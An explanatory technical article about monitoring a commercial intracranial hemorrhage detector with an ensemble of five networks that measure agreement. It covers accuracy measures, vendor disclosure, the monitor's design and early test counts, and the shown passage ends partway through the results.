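# Monitoring a black-box medical imaging classifier with a second model that checks agreement

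## Why a deployed imaging classifier is hard to monitor from outside

A medical imaging classifier is a program that sorts scans into categories, most often "finding present" or "finding absent". Most current ones are neural networks, whose behavior depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted by training on scans with known answers. Hospitals generally buy these classifiers from vendors, usually as black boxes. The hospital sees the scan that goes in and the answer that comes out, but not the training data, the architecture, the weights, or the intermediate scores the network computes.

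Monitoring a classifier means finding out, while it is in use, when its answers deserve less trust. One way to monitor a black box is to run other, independently trained models on the same scan and treat disagreement as a warning. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford University describe a monitor of this kind, the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). They tested it on a commercial detector of intracranial hemorrhage (ICH), or bleeding inside the skull, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), Fang, Cheuy and colleagues report that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorized by December 2025, so most of the black boxes in American medicine are of roughly this sort.

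### What the detector does

A patient who arrives in an emergency department after a fall, or with slurred speech or dizziness, may get a non-contrast head CT, a stack of X-ray cross-sections taken without injected dye. Doctors want to know quickly if there is a bleed, because some bleeds need surgery, and the clot-dissolving drugs that help in strokes caused by a clot are dangerous for a patient who is bleeding. Outside office hours, the first person to read the scan is often a resident, a doctor still training as a radiologist.

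Commercial ICH detectors sit between the scanner and that reader. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, RAPID ICH, worked at a Danish university hospital. The hospital's system automatically sent each head CT to the software in 5 mm thick slices. When the software detected a suspected bleed, it returned the relevant slices to the hospital's image archive with the label "suspected hemorrhage". Otherwise it returned nothing, and the researchers counted the absence of labelled slices as a "no". The software gave no probability or type of bleed, so nobody could tell from the archive whether a "no" was clear or borderline.

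Some products return more, such as the hStroke CT software in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, which also gives the type of hemorrhage and its volume. Either way, a radiologist still reads the scan, and the software is used for triage. A positive answer can move a scan to the front of the queue and direct the radiologist to particular slices.

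### Sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values

Measuring how well a detector works requires a reference standard, a judgment treated as the truth, such as the agreed reading of two senior neuroradiologists. Suppose a hospital scans the heads of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have a bleed according to the reference standard. The prevalence, or share of examined patients who have the condition, is then 10%. Suppose the detector reports a bleed in 90 of the 100 scans that have one and in 90 of the 900 that don't.

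Sensitivity is the share of bleeds that the detector catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of clean scans on which it answers no, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of yes answers that are right, 90 of 180, or 50%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of no answers that are right, 810 of 820, or 98.8%.

A radiologist at work has an answer in front of her and wants to know whether it is right, so the predictive values are the ones that bear on her decision. Unfortunately they move with prevalence even when the detector stays exactly the same. Take this detector to an outpatient clinic where only 20 of 1,000 patients have a bleed. It catches 18 of them and wrongly answers yes on 98 of the 980 clean scans. The PPV is now 18 of 116, or 15.5%, while the NPV has risen to 99.8%. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, the general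 formula is

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 90% in both places and hides all of this. (A program that answered no to every scan would score 90% at the hospital and 98% at the clinic.)

### Accuracy at clearance and accuracy in use

Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which the vendor shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that 668 of 691 devices were cleared this way, and they note that the pathway does not require independent clinical evidence for each new device. Prospective testing, on patients who arrive after the study begins, is rare. *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation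 of AI Medical Devices* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of 1,357 cleared AI devices to a registered prospective trial.

A hospital typically starts with accuracy figures from somebody else's scans, if it has any. Two studies tested how accurate commercial detectors of intracranial hemorrhage (ICH) are in practice. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) tested an unnamed detector on a year's worth of head CTs. Antulov and colleagues tested RAPID ICH on 844 consecutive emergency CTs from three months of 2021.

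| Detector | Scans with a bleed | Sensitivity at clearance | Sensitivity in use | Specificity at clearance | Specificity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed product, Chavoshi and colleagues | 3,136 of 48,208 (6.5%) | 93.6% | 81.5% | 92.3% | 97.4% |
| RAPID ICH 1.0, Antulov and colleagues | 63 of 844 (7.5%) | 89.9% | 87.3% | 94.3% | 74.0% |

The detectors fell short in opposite directions. The unnamed product missed nearly one bleed in five. It caught 95.9% of hemorrhages larger than 10 mm but 75.2% of small ones, and 86.8% of acute bleeds but 66.8% of chronic ones. Its specificity was better than at clearance. A stricter cut-off on the network's internal score would produce more misses and fewer false positives, but so would a patient mix with more small, chronic bleeds and more easy clean scans than the clearance test contained. These explanations call for different remedies, and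 nobody outside the vendor can easily tell them apart because the software does not output the score.

The 12-point drop may overstate the problem somewhat. Chavoshi and colleagues took most of their truth labels from GPT-4o, a language model that read the radiology reports. It did well on a test of 100 cases, with a specificity of 0.97. But at a prevalence of 6.5%, even a low error rate can produce a large share of false bleeds. If GPT-4o mislabelled just 1% of the 45,000 or so clean exams as bleeds, then about 450 of the 3,136 labelled bleeds were not bleeds, and the detector's measured sensitivity fell when it correctly classified those exams as negative. On the other hand, the team excluded post-operative hemorrhages and cases where the radiologist was uncertain, which a detector in daily use also has to process.

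In the Danish study, RAPID ICH's main problem was its 203 false positives. Antulov and colleagues attributed 71 of them to thickening of the dura (the tough membrane around the brain) and 58 to calcium deposits in the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces the brain's fluid. They suggest age as one possible reason, since calcifications become more common with age and the median patient was 67. The positive predictive value was 21.3%, so roughly four in five positive results were wrong. The software caught 55 of 63 bleeds, and with so few bleeds the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 76.5% to 94.4%, and includes the clearance figure. A first-year resident who read the same images reached 95.2% sensitivity and 90.8% specificity. The study tested version 1.0, which was current in 2021, so its results are poor evidence about how version 3.0, which has clearance figures of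 96.8% and 100%, would perform.

Accuracy in the published literature as a whole is higher than in either field test. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 95.3%. Part of the gap probably comes from how researchers choose their scans. In two earlier studies of RAPID ICH that Antulov and colleagues cite, 52% of the scans had a bleed. Prevalence alone does not affect specificity, but a sample with that many bleeds was assembled deliberately, and its scans without bleeds may include fewer difficult cases (old surgery, tumors, calcium) than an emergency department normally sees.

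### What vendors disclose about training data

If a hospital knew which scans a network had learned from, it could at least guess where the network would be weak. For example, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran ProFound AI, a commercial breast-cancer detector that gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three makes of machine. At a single cut-off of 23, it caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens machines, 90.5% on GE machines and 65.7% on Philips machines. The Philips figure rests on only 35 cancers, so its interval is wide (47.8% to 80.9%). The median score, which is based on far more data, was also lowest on Philips machines, at 3, compared with 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE.

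An executive at iCAD, the vendor, said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which likely explains the classifier's lower sensitivity on the Philips machine. iCAD had published no detailed account of the training set, so a clinic with a Philips machine could not have looked this up. When Blum and colleagues gave the Philips machine its own cut-off of 16, sensitivity rose to 77.1%, still well below that of the other machines. They could try this only because the product returns a score, and a hospital could not make the same adjustment to a detector that returns only yes or no.

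Most vendors publish very little that would help an outsider monitor their classifier. The FDA posts a summary for every device it clears, and Lin and colleagues reviewed the summaries of all 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, about three quarters of them in radiology. Of these summaries, 564 did not give the number of sites that the data came from, 660 gave no demographic characteristics, 368 gave no sample size, and only 166 (24%) reported a sensitivity. The paper's abstract uses the term "training sample size", but its text has only "sample sizes". The median reported size was 300 patients, so many of these samples are presumably test sets, which would mean that even fewer summaries gave the size of the training set.

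Public reporting has improved a little. Test or validation data were online for 28.4% of devices cleared from 2021 onward, compared with 1.6% of earlier ones. But complete sensitivity and specificity figures were disclosed for fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, and race or ethnicity was reported for 15.5%, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

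Vendors of radiology products sold in Europe also publish little about them. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, collected the public documents on 14 medium-to-high-risk radiology products with the CE mark, the European certificate of conformity. Seven had no public information on training data. The documents gave some account of where the data came from for five products and the make of the scanners for two, but did not give the scanner model for any. No vendor published an analysis of how certain its product's predictions are. One researcher did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, so the search may have missed some documents. Vendors may also tell paying customers or regulators things that they do not tell the public, so a hospital negotiating a contract should probably ask for this information.

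Sometimes a general description of a classifier's training data is available. Antulov and colleagues reported that RAPID ICH was trained on data from American and Australian patients from 2008 to 2018, with an experienced neuroradiologist's judgment as the ground truth. That description doesn't include how many of the patients were elderly people with calcium in the choroid plexus, which the Danish hospital would have needed to know.

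By the time of these studies, the law did not require much more disclosure. Writing in early 2024, Fehr and colleagues found no legal duty in the United States to give product information to the public. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* acknowledges that the FDA's summaries may lack information that some users need. In September 2025, Lin and colleagues wrote that there were still no predefined standards for reporting the efficacy, safety and risk of AI devices, before or after clearance. They also mention that a January 2025 US executive order repealed earlier transparency requirements for AI companies, with no immediate effect on medical devices.

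Fehr and colleagues write that the AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, would require transparency of medical AI products in Europe for the first time. In January 2023, Europe's public device register, EUDAMED, listed only four of the 14 products they studied and held no documentation of how the vendors had designed or developed them. Three years later, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* still describes the register as unfilled and short on detail about what products do and how their makers validated them.

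### Ways to estimate confidence, and the access they need

A hospital that can't get the training data might settle for a number for each scan that expresses how likely the classifier's answer is to be right. Machine-learning researchers have several methods for producing one. Fang, Johnston and colleagues review these methods in the EMM paper and find that they all need the training data, the weights or the network's intermediate outputs.

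Calibration requires the least access to the classifier. A network that answers a yes-or-no question first produces a raw score z, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a number between 0 and 1. Networks tend to produce values too close to 0 or 1, so this number is often not an accurate probability. To calibrate it, one collects scans with known answers and corrects the scores, for instance by dividing every z by a constant, until about 80% of the scans that score 0.8 have a bleed. This needs the score for each scan before the software's cut-off turns it into yes or no. ProFound AI's 0-to-100 score might be enough. RAPID ICH gives only a yes or no, so calibration can at best attach the positive predictive value (PPV) to every yes and the negative predictive value (NPV) to every no. In Denmark, that would have assigned 21% confidence to every positive answer, whether the scan showed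 a massive hemorrhage or a speck of calcium.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates a network's confidence by measuring how much its outputs vary when some of its units are switched off. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying on any few of them, and all the units are normally on once the network is in use. Monte Carlo dropout continues the random switching during use and runs the same scan through the network perhaps 50 times. A wide scatter among the outputs means low confidence. This method requires access to the network itself, including its weights, so that it can be run with dropout on. Bayesian neural networks use a similar idea but give each weight a range of plausible values instead of a single one, which only the developer can do because it is built in from the start.

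A deep ensemble consists of several copies of one network architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. The copies learn slightly different things and tend to disagree most where the training data doesn't determine the answer. The EMM paper also mentions a variant that derives the copies from one parent model and varies the augmentations (altered versions of the images). Building either kind of ensemble requires the vendor's architecture and training data.

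The last approach measures how far a scan lies from the network's training data. An inner layer of the network turns each scan into a list of numbers, f. One then computes the average μ of these lists across all the training scans, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers spread and vary together. A common measure for a new scan is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ), which is the distance from the average in units of the training set's spread. A large value means that little of the training data resembled the scan. The calculation requires the network's intermediate outputs and either the training scans or the vendor's values for μ and Σ.

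The hospital could substitute a network of its own and measure how far each new scan is from the hospital's past scans, but this would only identify scans that are unusual for the hospital. The Philips mammograms, which made up a quarter of the Swiss sample, were routine for the clinics but apparently unlike the detector's training data, so this method would have raised no concern about them.

Vendors face no technical barrier to running any of these methods in-house and returning the result with each answer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues write as though none do, and call every FDA-cleared radiology model in clinical use a black box. That description is slightly too broad, since some commercial products do return a score, but it is accurate for a detector like RAPID ICH.

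### What is left to the hospital

The hospital still has the scan, the detector's yes-or-no answer, and its own radiologists. It can have senior radiologists label a sample and then calculate sensitivity and other accuracy measures, as the Danish team did. Two senior neuroradiologists each made 844 readings to cover three months of work in one department. The results appeared in January 2026, more than four years after the scans, when version 3.0 had already replaced the version tested. Comparing the detector's answers with the written reports is quicker because radiologists already write them.

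Both exercises produce averages, and only after the radiologist has read the scan. A resident working overnight who gets a positive answer from the detector learns from them, at best, that such answers are right 21% of the time. She needs a second reading of the scan in front of her to learn anything about that scan in particular. Another model can provide one in the time she has, and comparing it with the detector's answer requires only the yes or no that the hospital already receives from the vendor.

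## How an agreement monitor processes a scan

Fang and colleagues at Stanford posted the EMM's design as a preprint in May 2025 and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* that October. The EMM compares the vendor's detector, which they call the primary model, with five neural networks they trained themselves, which they call sub-models. All six models check the same head CT for a bleed. The monitor then calculates the agreement level, which is the percentage of sub-models whose result matches the primary model's. With five sub-models, it can be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

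Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* compares this to doctors seeking second opinions. The comparison slightly overstates how independent the five sub-models are, because they all learned from the same collection of scans.

### Five convolutional networks

All five sub-models are convolutional neural networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights match a bright edge produces a large number wherever such an edge appears. Later layers apply filters to these results and respond to larger, more complicated patterns. The EMM's filters are three-dimensional and also slide through the stack of CT slices, so a network can take into account how a bright patch continues from one slice to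 the next.

Fang and colleagues built the monitor in two versions:

| Version | Sub-models |
|---|---|
| Large | ResNet-101, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169, DenseNet-201 |
| Small | ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 |

The numbers are layer counts. Networks with many layers are hard to train, and ResNet and DenseNet address this in different ways. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet, in which each group of layers learns only a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on x + F(x). If no correction is useful, the group can learn an F close to zero and pass on its input almost unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues used this design to train networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as deep as the earlier VGG networks.

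Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, gave each layer the outputs of all the layers before it. A stack of L layers then has L(L + 1)/2 connections, so five layers have 15 connections rather than the usual five. Later layers can reuse early results instead of relearning them, which reduces the number of weights.

Mixing architectures is meant to make the networks err on different scans. If all five went wrong on the same scans, the other four would add nothing to the first. The deep ensembles described earlier rely on random starting weights for variety, while the large EMM also varies the architecture. It is unclear how much this helps, because Fang and colleagues tested different numbers and sizes of sub-models but did not compare a mixed set with an equally large set from one family. The large EMM also has only two basic designs, with three DenseNets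 and two ResNets.

### Starting from photographs

Fang and colleagues started every sub-model from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, and continued the training on head CTs. A network that can sort photographs has filters for edges, textures and simple shapes, and some of these are also useful for CT images.

Photographs are flat, though, and the ImageNet filters are two-dimensional. To convert them, Fang and colleagues used a method that Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, invented for video and called inflation. An N × N filter becomes an N × N × N filter made of N copies of the original, with every weight divided by N. Suppose the flat filter gives the response

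r = Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

where the w are its weights and the x are the pixels beneath them. On a stack of N identical images, each copy in the inflated filter contributes r/N, and the N contributions add up to r again. Carreira and Zisserman call such a stack a "boring video", and they show that the whole inflated network gives the same output on it as the original network gives on the single image. The new network therefore starts out with everything the old one had learned.

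At the start of training, an inflated filter averages the flat filter's responses over N neighboring slices. Training then changes each copy of the flat filter separately, so the inflated filter can begin to respond to differences between slices.

Carreira and Zisserman's network correctly classified 71.1% of clips in a large video dataset when it started from ImageNet weights, and 68.4% when it started from scratch. Fang and colleagues did not make this comparison for head CTs, but they cite Merlin, an abdominal CT model, as an earlier success. According to *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model for Institution-Specific HCC Classification* (2026), Merlin reads scans with an inflated ResNet-152, and its developers could train it on a single graphics processor.

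Inflation does not address differences in slice thickness between CT scans. The EMM rescales each slice to pixels 0.45 mm wide but keeps the scanner's own slice thickness. A filter three pixels wide and three slices deep therefore always covers about 1.4 mm across, but it covers 15 mm in depth in a scan with 5 mm slices, like those the Danish hospital sent to RAPID ICH, and less than 4 mm in a scan with 1.25 mm slices. Carreira and Zisserman had a similar problem with time, and warned that filters which treat the third dimension like the other two are not necessarily the best choice. The networks have to learn to handle whatever mix of thicknesses the training scans contain.

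### The training scans and their labels

Those scans came from a public dataset of 25,312 head CTs that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) compiled for a programming contest in 2019. The CTs came from Stanford, Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia and the Universidade Federal de São Paulo. The organizers chose 60 volunteer neuroradiologists to label 874,035 slices (RSNA, 2020). The labels record which of five types of hemorrhage, if any, each slice shows.

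Fang and colleagues trained on 18,370 of these scans, about 41% of them with a bleed. That share is several times higher than in the emergency departments described earlier because of how the hospitals picked the scans. *RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection (RSNA-IHD) Dataset* (Flanders, Prevedello and colleagues, 2025) reports that São Paulo contributed every brain CT from one year, while Stanford used its radiology reports to choose a sample that was half positive. Thomas Jefferson searched its reports for particular types of hemorrhage. The public training set has almost the same proportion of bleeds, with 8,889 positive and 12,895 negative scans according to *A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability*. Fang and colleagues call their scans the complete dataset and don't explain why they have about 3,400 fewer than the public training set.

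The labels contain mistakes, but the most common kinds don't change whether a scan is labeled as having a bleed. Flanders and colleagues found that annotators most often marked a single slice when they meant to mark the whole scan. The next most common mistakes were marking slices beyond the visible bleed and choosing the wrong type of hemorrhage.

The program trains a network by repeatedly giving it some labelled scans, comparing its outputs with the labels and adjusting its weights slightly to reduce the error. Each of the five sub-models went through all the training scans 100 times, separately from the others. For each scan, the program picked a random run of 30 consecutive slices. A run from a positive scan that leaves out every slice with blood should be labelled negative. The RSNA's slice-by-slice labels would allow that correction, but Fang and colleagues don't say whether they made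 it.

A run of 30 slices at 512 × 512 pixels has 7.9 million values, about 150 times as many as a photograph at the 224 × 224 size common for image networks. The team's graphics processors had 48 GB of memory each, so they could handle only four scans at a time for the ResNets and two for the DenseNets. The team's server had four of these processors, which is expensive, but a university hospital could afford it. In the preprint, the team also promises to release the finished weights and code on GitHub, so another hospital might not need to repeat the training. The dataset's license is a more serious obstacle because it allows only academic and non-commercial use. A company that wanted to sell such a monitor would have to find other scans.

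### From the scan to five answers

Once the networks are trained, a new scan goes down two separate routes. The primary model gets the original file from the scanner. The copy for the sub-models first goes through preprocessing, which gives every scan the same orientation and pixel size and fits each slice into a grid of 512 × 512 pixels. At 0.45 mm per pixel the grid is 23 cm wide, enough for most heads. (The description of this step is slightly confusing. Fang and colleagues write that they cropped or padded the slices, but the software function they name shrinks or stretches an image, which would change the pixel size again.)

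Each sub-model takes 30 slices at a time. *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* reports that scans in the RSNA dataset have about 35 slices on average, so one window covers most but not all of a typical scan. The program therefore moves the window along the stack and runs the network at each position. If the window moves one slice at a time, a 35-slice scan has six positions. Fang and colleagues say that the windows overlap but don't say by how much.

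For each window the network produces two raw scores, z₁ for "bleed" and z₀ for "no bleed". The softmax function turns them into a probability:

p = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁))

With two scores, this is the earlier single-score formula with z₁ − z₀ in place of z. The sub-model's result for the whole scan is the average of p over all windows.

Averaging can miss small bleeds near the ends of the stack. Suppose a network gives 0.95 to any window that contains a certain bleed and 0.05 to any window that doesn't. If the bleed is visible only on the top slice of a 35-slice scan, it falls in one window out of six, and the average is (0.95 + 5 × 0.05)/6 = 0.20. The scan would be classified as negative even though the network detected the bleed in one window. In scans with many thin slices, averaging can also miss bleeds in the middle. With 120 slices there are 91 windows, a bleed on one central slice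 falls in 30 of them, and the average is about 0.35. Using the highest window score instead of the average would catch these bleeds, but a single false positive among 91 windows would then make the whole scan positive.

The last step turns the average into a yes or no. Fang and colleagues don't give their cut-off, but 0.5 is the usual choice. That is fairly lenient for networks trained on a set in which 41% of scans had a bleed. Suppose a sub-model's probabilities are accurate for that mix and it gives a scan 0.5. In a department where 6.5% of scans have a bleed, the prior odds are about ten times lower, so the true probability for the same scan is roughly 9%, but the sub-models would still classify it as a bleed.

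### Computing the agreement level

Let y be the primary model's answer, 1 for a bleed and 0 for none, and let aₖ be the answer of sub-model k. With K sub-models,

agreement level = 100% × (number of sub-models with aₖ = y) / K.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode, here with a cut-off of 0.5:

```
y = primary_model(scan)                # 1 = bleed, 0 = no bleed
volume = preprocess(scan)
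matches = 0
for network in sub_models:             # five networks
    p = average of network(window) over all 30-slice windows of volume
    a = 1 if p >= 0.5 else 0
    if a == y:
        matches = matches + 1
agreement = 100 * matches / 5
```

Take an invented patient who has fallen and has a thin layer of blood along the inside of the skull. The scan has 35 slices, and the primary model answers no. ResNet-101 gives the six windows 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.70, which average 0.81, so its answer is yes. The other four sub-models go through the same steps:

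| Sub-model | Average probability | Answer | Matches the primary model's "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.81 | yes | no |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | yes | no |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.47 | no | yes |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.22 | no | yes |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.58 | yes | no |

Two of the five answers match the primary model's, so the agreement level is 40%. If the primary model had answered yes, the same five answers would have given 60%. The agreement level therefore describes the primary model's answer, not the scan.

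The agreement level is also not the probability that the primary model's answer is right. In a clinic where few patients have bleeds, a "no" with 40% agreement may well be right nine times out of ten. Somebody has to measure how often the primary model is right at each agreement level, separately for its "yes" and "no" answers, on scans with a reference standard. Whether the monitor flags an answer as deserving less confidence depends on those measurements. With the thresholds that Fang and colleagues chose, the monitor flags a "yes" at 40% agreement but not a "no", so it would not flag this patient's scan.

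### Why the sub-models repeat the primary model's task

A second hemorrhage detector answers the same question as the primary model, so the program can compare their answers directly. A simpler monitor could check for blurred images or for patients unlike those the hospital usually sees, but the primary model can also miss a bleed in a sharp scan of an ordinary patient.

The comparison is fair only if "bleed" is defined the same way for the detector and the sub-models. Flanders and colleagues describe the RSNA labels as covering acute hemorrhages. If a vendor trained its detector to report old bleeds too, the sub-models might disagree with it even when both worked as intended, and the hospital would see a flag with no error to correct.

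The sub-models also need training scans labelled for the particular finding, such as hemorrhage. After training, they need no labels because the program only compares the models' answers with each other. The agreement level can therefore be ready before the radiologist has read the scan, although Fang and colleagues give no processing times.

The method is hard to extend because each new application needs its own labelled data. A monitor for brain bleeds, for example, cannot check a detector of lung clots. In their 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues call this reliance on labelled data a practical limitation, especially for hospitals with limited staff or computing power. They suggest in the EMM paper that language models could extract labels from existing radiology reports, as Chavoshi and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Another option is to start from a large model already trained on unlabelled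 scans and use a small labelled set only for the final training.

### Monitoring compared with voting

With five hemorrhage detectors of its own, a hospital might wonder why it shouldn't just use their majority answer. In the invented case above, three of five sub-models found the bleed that the primary model missed. A majority vote would have answered yes and been right. (If the primary model had a vote too, the result would be a three-three tie.)

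The agreement level also determines the result of a vote among the five sub-models. At 60% or more, the vote confirms the primary model's answer, and at 40% or less, the vote reverses it. Monitoring uses the same information as voting, but when the models disagree, the monitor leaves the primary model's answer in place and shows the radiologist how much support it has.

Suppose a primary model is wrong on 60 of 1,000 scans. Most of the sub-models disagree with it on 100 scans, and it is wrong on 40 of these and right on the other 60. Letting the majority vote overrule the primary model would correct 40 errors but create 60 new ones, raising the total from 60 to 80. If a radiologist instead reviews the 100 scans and gets them all right, only the 20 errors without majority disagreement remain, but 60 of the reviews are false alarms, scans the primary model had already classified correctly.

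Voting reduces errors only if the primary model is wrong on more than half of the scans where it is outvoted. Monitoring can help when that share is much lower, as long as the primary model is wrong more often on scans where the models disagree than on randomly chosen scans (here 40% versus 6%) and the radiologist is more accurate than the software. The sub-models can be less accurate than the primary model they check.

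If the sub-models were clearly more accurate than the primary model, voting would be the better method, and the hospital should probably reconsider paying for the product. But switching to voting would also mean replacing an FDA-cleared detector with five uncleared research networks.

A vote also loses the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one, which affects the confidence level the EMM assigns. According to Stanford Medicine's article, clinicians can have high confidence if a majority of the sub-models agree with the primary model. Under the paper's stricter thresholds, confidence goes up only when all five agree.

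### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

The FDA-cleared product in the Stanford study returns a yes or no and marks slices as suspicious. The monitor would be more informative if the vendor also supplied the score behind the answer. For example, if the primary model answers yes on two scans and three of five sub-models agree each time, the monitor reports 60% for both. But the hidden score could be 0.52 on one scan and 0.99 on the other. The first would be a borderline scan on which no model is confident, and the second would be a real conflict between a very confident primary model and two of the sub-models.

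The vendor's cut-off is also hidden, which can make the models' answers disagree even when their scores are similar. If all six networks give a scan 0.55 but the vendor requires 0.6 for a yes, the primary model answers no, all five sub-models answer yes, and the agreement level is 0%. Scores from different networks are not strictly comparable without calibration, but the same problem occurs with calibrated scores. A hospital with access to the scores could see that only the cut-offs differed.

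Some of the information loss occurs because the EMM converts each sub-model's probability to yes or no before counting. Five values of 0.49 and five values of 0.01 therefore both give 100% agreement with a "no". The EMM could report the average probability instead, which is 0.54 in the invented case. But a busy radiologist can understand "two of five agree" at once, which is not true of an uncalibrated probability.

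The monitor also doesn't use the slices that the primary model marks. The primary model might mark a speck of calcium low in the brain while the sub-models respond to a real bleed near the top, and the agreement level would still be 100%. A radiologist who trusted the answer and looked only at the marked slices could find the calcium, dismiss it and miss the bleed.

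## Testing the monitor against ground truth

Fang and colleagues tested the EMM on 2,919 head CTs from Stanford to find out whether the primary model is wrong more often when sub-models disagree with it.

### What a monitor has to detect

A monitor is meant to detect the primary model's mistakes rather than the disease, so a scan with a massive hemorrhage is an ordinary case for the monitor if the primary model found the hemorrhage. In *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey quotes David Larson, one of the lab's directors, explaining that the team judged the EMM by how well it separates the primary model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise treats the general problem as a classification task, predicting whether the classifier got a case right.

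Every case then falls into one of four cells:

| | Primary model wrong | Primary model right |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the case | caught error | false alarm |
| Monitor doesn't flag the case | missed error | no action needed |

The accuracy measures from the beginning also apply to the monitor, with "error" in place of "bleed". The monitor's sensitivity is the share of the primary model's errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it doesn't flag. Its PPV is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and its NPV is the share of unflagged answers that are correct. The primary model's error rate replaces prevalence.

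When the primary model is very accurate, its errors are rare, so most of the monitor's flags can be false alarms, as with a test for a rare disease. Suppose the primary model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 scans, and the monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones. It then flags 16 wrong answers and 196 correct ones, so only 7.5% of the flagged answers are wrong.

### The Stanford scans and their labels

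Of the 2,919 scans, 1,315 show a bleed and 1,604 don't, a prevalence of 45%. The patients were 2 months to 104 years old, with a median age of 67, and almost equally divided between men and women. Fang and colleagues don't give the dates of the scans or say how they chose them, but the prevalence is far above the 16.7% they found in routine work, in 8,935 Stanford head CTs from July to November 2024.

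The preprint also doesn't say where its "ground-truth labels" for bleeds came from, how many people read each scan, or what happened when readers disagreed. The exception is a subset of 281 scans that the team annotated in detail for a separate analysis. A neuroradiology fellow (a qualified radiologist in specialist training) reviewed and validated the "clinical labels" of these scans. That phrase suggests the labels originally came from the patients' records.

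The source of the labels can change the results considerably. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray networks at one American hospital, where a program had produced the labels by searching radiology reports. Both networks separated sick from healthy patients better at two hospitals in Hanoi than at the American hospital. One network's score rose from 0.829 to 0.893, where 1 is perfect. Five radiologists set the Hanoi labels by consensus, and the researchers think cleaner labels may explain the gain.

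Label errors are a particular problem when testing a monitor because many look like shared errors. About 53% of the clean scans in the Stanford set get a "no" from the primary model and all five sub-models. If 40 clean scans had the label "bleed" by mistake, roughly 21 of them would therefore appear in the results as bleeds that every network missed. The opposite mistake, labeling a bleed as clean, hides shared errors. If a radiologist overlooked a faint bleed and the label came from her report, six networks that also missed it would all be scored as correct.

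### The counts for the FDA-cleared detector

Fang and colleagues report the results for the FDA-cleared product as counts. The percentages in the right-hand column of the table below, and the others here unless otherwise noted, were calculated from those counts.

| Primary model's answer | Sub-models | Primary right | Primary wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | all five agree | 632 | 21 | 3.2% |
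| Yes | at least one disagrees | 151 | 39 | 20.5% |
| No | all five agree | 847 | 117 | 12.1% |
| No | at least one disagrees | 697 | 415 | 37.3% |
| Either | all five agree | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Either | at least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

(The preprint says "partial agreement" for the rows with disagreement, but the four groups add up to all 2,919 scans, so these rows must also include the cases in which no sub-model agreed.)

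The preprint splits each group into "ICH positive" and "ICH negative" cases. These labels must be the primary model's predictions, not the true diagnoses. On that reading, the patients with a bleed are the true positives and false negatives (632 + 151 + 415 + 117 = 1,315), and the patients without one are the true negatives and false positives (847 + 697 + 39 + 21 = 1,604). Both totals match the test set. If the labels were the true diagnoses, only 632 + 151 + 39 + 21 = 843 patients would have a bleed.

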